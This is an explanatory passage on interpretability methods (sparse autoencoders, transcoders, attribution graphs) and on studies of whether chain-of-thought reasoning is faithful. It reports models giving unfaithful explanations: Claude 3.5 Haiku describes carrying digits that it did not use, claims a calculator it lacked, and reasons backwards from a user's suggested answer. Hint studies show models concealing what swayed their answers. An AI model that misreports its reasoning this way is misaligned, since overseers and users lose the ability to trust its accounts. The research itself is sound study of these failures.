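Each experiment has a different weakness, so researchers get the most reliable results by combining them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, recommends backing up activation patching with ablation, path patching, new families of prompts, and control patches of unrelated activations. The controls show how much the output changes when one disturbs a part of the network that should not matter. New prompts test whether an explanation holds beyond the sentences that suggested it.

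It also helps to state the proposed mechanism precisely enough to predict the result of a patch. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Suppose the explanation for the name task is that a head carries only the position of the repeated name. Replacing the head's activation with one from any other sentence that has the repetition in the same place should then leave the answer unchanged. In an interchange intervention, researchers instead swap in an activation that should carry a different value and check whether the output changes to the predicted answer.

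A stricter test can still give a false positive if the explanation is too flexible. Interchange interventions often use a learned translation between activations and the variables in the explanation. Sutter and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, showed that a complex enough translation can match almost any explanation to almost any network, even one with random weights. Restricting the translation to simple, linear forms reduces this risk but may miss mechanisms that do not have that form.

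Circuits found this way are seldom small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. The components outside it may handle unusual cases or do the same job in a different way.

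## How much of a model's computation can be traced?

The circuit for choosing a name in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads and leaves the MLPs almost entirely unexplained. To trace a computation through an MLP, researchers need units smaller than a whole layer. Neurons are small enough, since each one computes a single number, but many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that several unrelated things activate them. If a neuron responded to both legal citations and recipes, its activation alone would not show which of the two had affected the output.

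### More features than neurons

A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction or unit that represents one concept.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, which can take negative values, and has to represent three features. It can give them directions spaced evenly around a circle:

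Texas = (1, 0)

poetry = (−0.5, 0.87)

French = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a text concerns Texas but not poetry or French, the activation is (1, 0). Reading a feature means multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. This gives 1 for Texas and 0 for poetry and French, so the overlap causes no error. If Texas and poetry are both present, the activation is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87). French still reads as 0, but Texas and poetry each read as 0.5, half their correct value. If all three are present, their directions cancel to (0, 0), and all three features read as 0.

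Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. Features in language are plausibly sparse, because most concepts are absent from most sentences. Superposition also explains why the neurons are hard to interpret. In this example, the first neuron's activation changes with all three features, and the second's rises for poetry and falls for French.

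### Sparse autoencoders

In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance, or how many there are. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to learn them from a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature values f, most of them zero, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

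x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b_pre and b_enc. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. In the basic version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, with weight λ, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from few features. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the directions long.

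The sparsity penalty causes some of the reconstruction error. If the activation is (1, 0) and the Texas feature takes the value f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature settles at 0.9 and the reconstruction omits a tenth of the activation. The error is larger when the dictionary has no feature for a concept.

The penalty also favors features that are too specific. With Texas and poetry both at full strength, two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ. A fourth feature pointing in the direction (0.5, 0.87), for Texan poetry, would reconstruct the same activation with a penalty of only λ. Larger dictionaries have room for many such combinations, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, encountered it with a related tool. They wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes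 with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Specific features can also take over cases from a general one, so a feature for American cities might not respond to New York or Los Angeles.

Barez and colleagues also list instability across seeds as a failure. Two dictionaries trained on the same model can learn different features when only their random starting values differ. One might learn Texas and poetry separately while the other learns the combination. A dictionary is therefore one workable way to divide up the activations, and researchers can't treat it as an inventory of the concepts the model uses.

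### Replacing the MLPs

An autoencoder describes the information at one point in a network but not how the network computed it. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with sparse features in between. It can then stand in for the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, then the features aˡ and the predicted MLP output ŷˡ are

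aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} aᵏ

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. As with autoencoders, training penalises both prediction errors and active features.

The cross-layer design exists because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but merging can hide real steps. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version did not show.

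Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

Half is too few for studying a particular answer, so the researchers adjust the replacement for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add back an error term, which is the exact difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from every other position, and the divisors that rescale the residual stream. The adjusted replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.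 But the adjustments guarantee this match, and identical outputs can come from different computations, as the two lamp networks showed.

### Building and checking an attribution graph

Freezing the attention patterns and divisors makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear, which is what allows the researchers to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

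edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation. The weight w measures how well the direction the source writes, carried forward by the residual stream and the frozen attention, matches the direction the target reads. The incoming edges add up exactly to the target's value before the threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2.0 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". If another feature adds 0.9, an inhibiting feature subtracts 0.3, and an error term whose meaning is unknown adds 0.6, the total is 3.2.

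Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the unimportant ones. It takes the absolute value of each edge, scales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1, and puts them in a matrix A. The total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to the answer, that path has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A direct edge of 0.1 from "Dallas" to the answer would raise the total influence of "Dallas" on the answer to 0.4. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

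Researchers then label each remaining feature by reading texts on which it is active, and group features that play the same role. In a graph for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, they grouped three features that respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, because only its first letter mattered here. This grouping is a matter of judgement, and attempts to automate it did not work well enough.

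The graph describes the replacement model, so each path is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test a path, the researchers change a group of features in the original and measure the effect on later features and on the output. They usually set the group to a negative multiple of its normal value, because setting it to zero often has too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the effect is small because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

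These tests are not fully independent, because the experiment holds MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, which almost guarantees that a feature will affect the features it connects to directly. The researchers also tended to choose the layer that gave the largest effect. The informative results are therefore the indirect effects further downstream, especially those on the output. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Agreement was much worse many layers after a change, because errors compound from layer to layer.

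### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

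The attribution graph contained a two-step route and a shortcut. On the two-step route, features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activated a group of features for Texas. None of the Texas features was specific to a city, and one was usually active in texts about Texan law and government. Features for the word "capital" activated a second group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. Together, the two groups raised the score for "Austin", both directly and through features that promote that word specifically. The shortcut ran directly from the "Dallas" features to the features that promote "Austin".

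The researchers labelled and grouped the features before running any interventions, then set one group at a time to −2 times its normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" shut off the Texas features and the features promoting "Austin" but left the features promoting capitals in general largely intact. The model then gave other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting the word "capital" weakened the features promoting capitals but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the features promoting capitals, the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals.

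A more demanding test was to replace the intermediate step. The researchers ran similar prompts about other places, found the features that took the role of Texas, and activated them in the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas group. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these results:

| Place in the other prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Strength | Model's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
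| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The prompt still asked about the state containing Dallas every time. A memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" could not produce these answers, so the model has a step that takes a place and supplies its capital, and that step can determine its answer. The interventions don't show how much of the original answer came through the model's representation of Texas and how much through the shortcut. Strengths of 8× are also far outside normal activity, so the last three rows are weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily works. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places other than American states fit less naturally into this circuit.

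### Planning a rhyme

The second trace concerns a couplet. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

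An important part of the path traced back from the word "rabbit" ran through the line break before the second line. The "it" at the end of the first line activated features for words that rhyme with "it". These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which in turn promoted "rabbit" six words later. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were ordinary ones that are also active when the model reads those words.

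The researchers then changed features at the line break, leaving the words "His hunger was like a starving" in place, and recorded how the line ended.

| Change at the line break | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% |
| Suppress both and add "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14% |
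| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Replace the "it" rhyme with an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% |

When the researchers suppressed the rhyme features, the model still chose animals that might be starving, so the rhyme and the meaning of the line depend on partly separate features. The researchers also tried adding "green" at each token in turn, and it affected the ending only at the line break.

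These results could still mean that the model stores a rhyming word early and uses it only at the end. Tracing what led to the word "like" tested whether the stored word also shapes the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are active before comparisons, which in turn promoted "like". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the continuation of "His hunger was" from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The early features therefore affect the words leading up to the rhyme, which is the best evidence that they work as a plan.

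The model does not firmly commit to one word, though. In 500 samples of the whole second line without any intervention, the line ended in "habit" 34% of the time, "it" 34% and "rabbit" only 22%. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green" made 73% of lines end in "green".

They also added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems and reported that the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. That figure may be somewhat too high, since one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word.

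### What the traces leave out

These are two of the best results from a method that usually produces less. Lindsey and colleagues estimate, without a formal measurement, that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Part of the remainder is in the error terms. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. The 10-million-feature transcoder for the 18-layer model had a lower error, about 11.5%, but small errors add up along a path. For one prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report that the graph accounted for 80% of the input to the important nodes. When they traced all the influence on the answer back to its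 origins, they found that only 61% came from the words of the prompt and the other 39% came from error terms, which have no known cause.

This compounding limits how long a chain of reasoning the method can follow. If every step were 80% explained, two steps would be 64% explained and five steps only 33%. Unusual text makes the problem worse. The researchers asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. They could not trace how it had recognised the request, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

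A second gap comes from freezing the attention patterns. The attribution graph shows what information attention moves between positions, but not why the model attends to one position rather than another. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt", a model can use an induction head to predict "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one, not that the repeated "Aunt" led the model to attend to the earlier "Sally". The new method explains less of this example than older work on attention heads did.

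The omission can remove the main point of an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. They then found three features that are active on correct options, and showed by intervention that these matter. They could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

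The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's absence can be the cause of an answer. For instance, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answered requires knowing why the "unable to answer" features were inactive, which the researchers found only by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names. In another case, according to a graph, activating a feature for unknown names should have made the model decline to answer, but it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues say that such failures were uncommon in their case studies.

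Length also limits what can be traced. The researchers had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, a ten-thousandth of what Kimi K3 accepts. Each graph explains a single output token, but an argument may run for several paragraphs without any one token settling it. Understanding a graph could take a researcher over an hour, and according to Anthropic's summary, it takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words.

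Mapping the connections between features that hold for every input would, in principle, avoid the need to trace each prompt separately, but superposition adds misleading connections to the map. In the two-neuron example, multiplying the directions for Texas and poetry gives −0.5, which looks like an inhibiting connection even though the two concepts are unrelated. A transcoder with millions of features has many such accidental connections, some very strong, between features that may never be active together. Ameisen and colleagues filtered them by giving more weight to pairs of features that are often active together. This revealed many sensible connections, but the filter tends to miss real inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active alongside it. Their clearest general map was for adding two-digit numbers, where they could test every possible problem.

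### Circuits made of neurons

Some of these problems come from the transcoder, which researchers can sometimes do without. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP's outputs to the residual stream, where the choice of axes is arbitrary. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. Rotating the axes there would change the computation, so the individual numbers are more natural units. Switching from outputs to activations was enough to make the circuits about 100 times smaller.

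They tested it on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb should be "does", not "do", even though the plural noun "managers" is closer. They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. They scored each neuron much as in attribution patching, measuring the output by the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. But they calculated the gradient on a version of the model with its nonlinear parts, including attention, frozen. This needs one backward pass, compared with the ten they used for integrated gradients, and it gave smaller circuits.

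To evaluate a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation in the original model. With about 200 neurons left unchanged, counting a neuron separately at each token position, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. When they ablated those 200 instead, nearly all of the preference disappeared. On this task, circuits of sparse autoencoder features had to be about as large to do equally well.

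Neurons are already part of the model, so they leave no reconstruction error in the MLPs and need no extra training. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the study of cities, states and capitals in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons. Because a different group found a similar two-step mechanism in another company's model without using a transcoder, the Texas step is much less likely to be an artifact of Anthropic's tool.

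However, a small circuit can still be hard to read. A set of 200 neurons can reproduce subject-verb agreement, a simple task with two possible answers, even if nobody can say what each neuron represents. In an earlier comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on two automated measures of interpretability. In late 2026, researchers still disagreed about how readable individual neurons are.

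### Attention and longer texts

Changing the units does not solve the problem with attention, since Arora and colleagues freeze the attention patterns too. Ameisen and colleagues outlined a way to explain them. A head decides how strongly one position attends to another by multiplying information from both. If fᵢ and gⱼ are the active features at the two positions, uᵢ and vⱼ their directions, and M the matrix that the head uses to compare positions, then, leaving out errors and rescaling,

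attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (uᵢ · M vⱼ)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. In the multiple-choice question, a large term might pair a feature for needing an answer with a feature for a correct option. Tracing is difficult because there are so many pairs. With 235 active features at each position, one head has about 55,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions, and several heads may share the computation. Barez and colleagues also cover methods that train a model to use sparse attention from the start, but these produce a new model that is easier to trace and don't explain existing ones.

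Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to syntax or particular words. In preliminary experiments on longer texts, Anthropic researchers gave up some detail by averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. This gives one list of active features per turn instead of one per token.

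In one test, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones, which often preserve particular phrases. Averaging also discards the order of the tokens, so these features can help a researcher find a turn worth examining, but not trace the steps that produced it.

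## When a model gives its reasons, are they the real ones?

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out the steps. An attribution graph for 36 + 59, from the same study as the Dallas prompt, shows two paths running in parallel. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

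When the researchers asked how it had got its answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the "95" in that conversation too and found the same features active. Attribution graphs omit a lot, so a carrying step could in principle be in the untraced part. But an intervention confirmed that the last-digit feature affects answers. The same feature is active when the model predicts the year of a journal volume, which amounts to adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

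The model's reply describes carrying, as people do when they add on paper, probably because it learned to explain addition by predicting text that people wrote. Its ability to add developed separately, as training kept whatever internal steps produced the right digits. No text in the training data describes those steps, and ordinary training never compares a model's explanation with its activations. A model can therefore learn to add and to explain addition without any connection between the two skills.

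In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people or resembles the reasons they would give, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. The carrying story is highly plausible and, as far as anyone can tell, unfaithful. The paper also cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Some researchers doubt that a model has any access to its own computation to report from, which is a question to test with experiments on its internal states.

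### Reasons written before the answer

The model's reply about carrying came after its answer, so the reply could not have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use any result written there in all later steps. If a model writes "5 × 12 = 60" and then uses the 60, the text is part of the computation as well as a report on it.

A model's written reasoning can be part of its computation and still misreport it. In one test, Haiku had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out unaided. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the attribution graph showed no sign of a calculation. In another version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku then gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the user's answer, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. The multiplication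 in the written steps is correct, so they are misleading only about where the 0.8 came from.

The researchers checked this by changing the suggested answer, and each time the reasoning ended at the new suggestion. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Someone who read only one transcript of each kind would have had little evidence to distinguish them.

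### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

Drawing attribution graphs for thousands of answers would take far too long. The hint test avoids the need by introducing a cause that the researchers already know about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Choose a wrong option, and ask the question again with a hint that points to it.
3. Keep only the cases where the model's answer changes to the hinted option.
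4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple proportion:

acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that changed to the hinted option)

If a hint changes 40 of 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The other 60 answers don't count, because there was no influence to report.

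*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who wrote prompts whose example questions always had the right answer in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on new questions and picked B even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified the wrong option as though it followed from the question.

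Those models predate reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with published weights. The questions were 300 from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 35,856 runs with hints, 10,276 answers changed to the hinted option in cases that a judge could assess from the text. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9%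 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. The kind of hint mattered too:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

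These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's judge required the reasoning to rely on the hint, not just mention it. A more lenient procedure, which accepted any matching phrase and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor's opinion, the judge's figure was 53.9% and the lenient procedure's was 97.3%. So the models nearly always brought up the professor, but in almost half the cases the judge did not find that the answer rested on the professor's view. Such text shows that the model registered the hint but gives a different reason for the answer, so it can help a reader find possible influences but not the deciding one.

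Studies differ so widely on how often DeepSeek-R1 mentions hints that a single rate means little. Chen and colleagues report 39%, Young reports 74.8%, and Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans that found 59%. To explain the higher rate, Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the judge applied a broader definition. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, mentioned hints only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1, so training to reason at length seems to have made R1 much more likely to mention them.

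Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models can give different answers to the same question, and that small changes in wording can alter an answer for no evident reason. Suppose that rewording a question makes a model switch to one of the three other options 9% of the time. About 3% of its answers would then land on the hinted option by chance, and the test would count them as concealed influence. Young's hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model, so chance switches at this rate would not overturn the results. They could still distort the rate for a weak hint, and a single run without the hint doesn't show how common they are.

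The hints in these studies also point to wrong answers, which may make them stand out. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that holds more widely, the tests overstate how often models report the ordinary, useful influences on their answers.

Most users see only a model's final answer and its short justification. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared that text with the model's reasoning for 10,506 answers that followed a hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, such words appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the 819 answers. The comparison relied on keyword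 lists that included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in a longer text. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference as large as GPT-OSS-120B's. Users who ask such a model for its reasons and read only the answer will miss most of what is in its reasoning text.

### Three things to ask of a chain of thought

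A model could acknowledge every hint and still write reasoning that had no effect on its answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) therefore breaks faithfulness into three properties. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer.

- C is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer: H(A | C) is low.
- C is complete if, once one has read it, the prompt adds nothing about the answer: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
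- C is necessary if changing it changes A.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers use hint tests to detect failures of completeness. If a hint in the prompt determines the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, someone who reads only the reasoning lacks relevant information.

Jia and colleagues compared two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. They then measured necessity by preventing the answer from drawing on the chain of thought. This changed Qwen3-8B's answers less than the other model's, the opposite of what they expected. They concluded that the measure was unreliable, and a second measure based on gradients gave the expected order.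 But they also say the three properties are logically independent, so a model that reports its influences more fully might really depend less on having written them down.

### Does the written reasoning do any work?

The most direct way to test whether a model needs its written reasoning is early answering, in which researchers cut the chain of thought short and make the model answer at once. If the answer matches the one it would have given after the full chain, the remaining text did not change it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models, and also tested the effects of inserting mistakes into the reasoning and paraphrasing it. They found that how much the models depended on the text varied greatly from task to task.

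In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B using early answering and two other methods. They trained probes to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations up to a given point, and they had another language model read the text so far and report whether it indicated an answer. Ordinary probes, which read one token's activation, did barely better than chance, but probes that learned which tokens to draw on and pooled their activations predicted the answer successfully.

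On MMLU questions, the probe and early answering both accurately predicted the model's final answer from the start of its reasoning, well before the text indicated one. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had already assigned more than 90% probability to the final answer before the model wrote its first word. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

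On GPQA questions, the probe and early answering started much lower, and their accuracy rose along with that of the model reading the text. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA, so on the harder questions, reading the text improved accuracy about as fast as probing the activations. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference fell less, from 0.435 on MMLU to 0.227 on GPQA.

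Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model already has a confident answer but keeps reasoning without revealing it. That label may be too harsh, because further reasoning could expose a mistake, just as adding up a bill a second time is useful even if the total stays the same. When DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered in the middle of a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Across MMLU responses, backtracking and sudden realisations were less than half as common per step when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout as in other responses. The words "wait" and "actually" therefore tend to accompany real uncertainty, although the researchers found that neither the change in the probe's prediction nor the change in the text consistently came first.

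### Inserting an error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the text constrains what follows it. They took questions that the model had answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The continuation can carry the error through to a wrong answer. It can also correct the error openly, or reach the right answer as if the error weren't there. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave these results over 21,238 continuations:

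| Questions | Accuracy without errors | Error carried through to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu had inserted wrong numbers or operations on GSM8K and false claims on the other two, so the type of error could have explained the contrast. They then added the missing combinations. False claims carried through only 6.5% of the time on GSM8K, while wrong numbers carried through 64.5% of the time on the multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Task difficulty explained far more of the variation than the type of error. Difficulty here means how often Gemma fails, so a stronger model might ignore errors that Gemma follows.

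The other two outcomes are harder to separate. Among continuations that did not carry the error through, the share classed as silently ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions. The distinction matters because a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3" has plainly used the text. Ignoring an error does not show that the chain of thought is useless, because the question and the earlier steps are still in the model's context, and it may compute the missing result again. Self-repair causes the same problem when researchers remove an attention head.

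### Which steps matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided unnatural edits by letting the model continue from its own text. At each step they generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended in the model's original answer. The importance of a step a, written after the text s, is then

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability, before the step, of reaching that answer, and Q(s, a) is the probability after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two steps that both look like routine checking. In the first, it wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and would check again, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, because it led to a wrong sign.

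Few steps changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points, though problems from a hard mathematics competition nearly always had at least one such step, while easy problems often had none. Language models asked to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model to pick out these steps helped much more on responses that ended in a wrong answer than on those that ended in a right one. So the text of a step is a poor guide to its effect, at least for the small Qwen3 models in this study.

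A step may be necessary even if its measured importance is zero. Suppose a model always multiplies two large numbers correctly when it writes out the steps, and never when it doesn't. Its probability of success is 100% before the first step and after each one, so every step scores zero, even though the model fails without them. This happens because the measure compares each step with what the model would otherwise have written, which here is much the same.

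The three experiments used different methods and models, but all found that reasoning matters more when the question is hard for the model. Boppana and colleagues also found that, on the same MMLU questions, the eventual answer was easier to read at the start of the reasoning in the largest version of DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models derived from it. As models improve, there may therefore be more questions on which the written reasoning adds little.

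### Explanations that improve predictions

Hint tests work only if the hint changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this will happen less often as models improve, leaving little to measure. They instead judge explanations by simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs.

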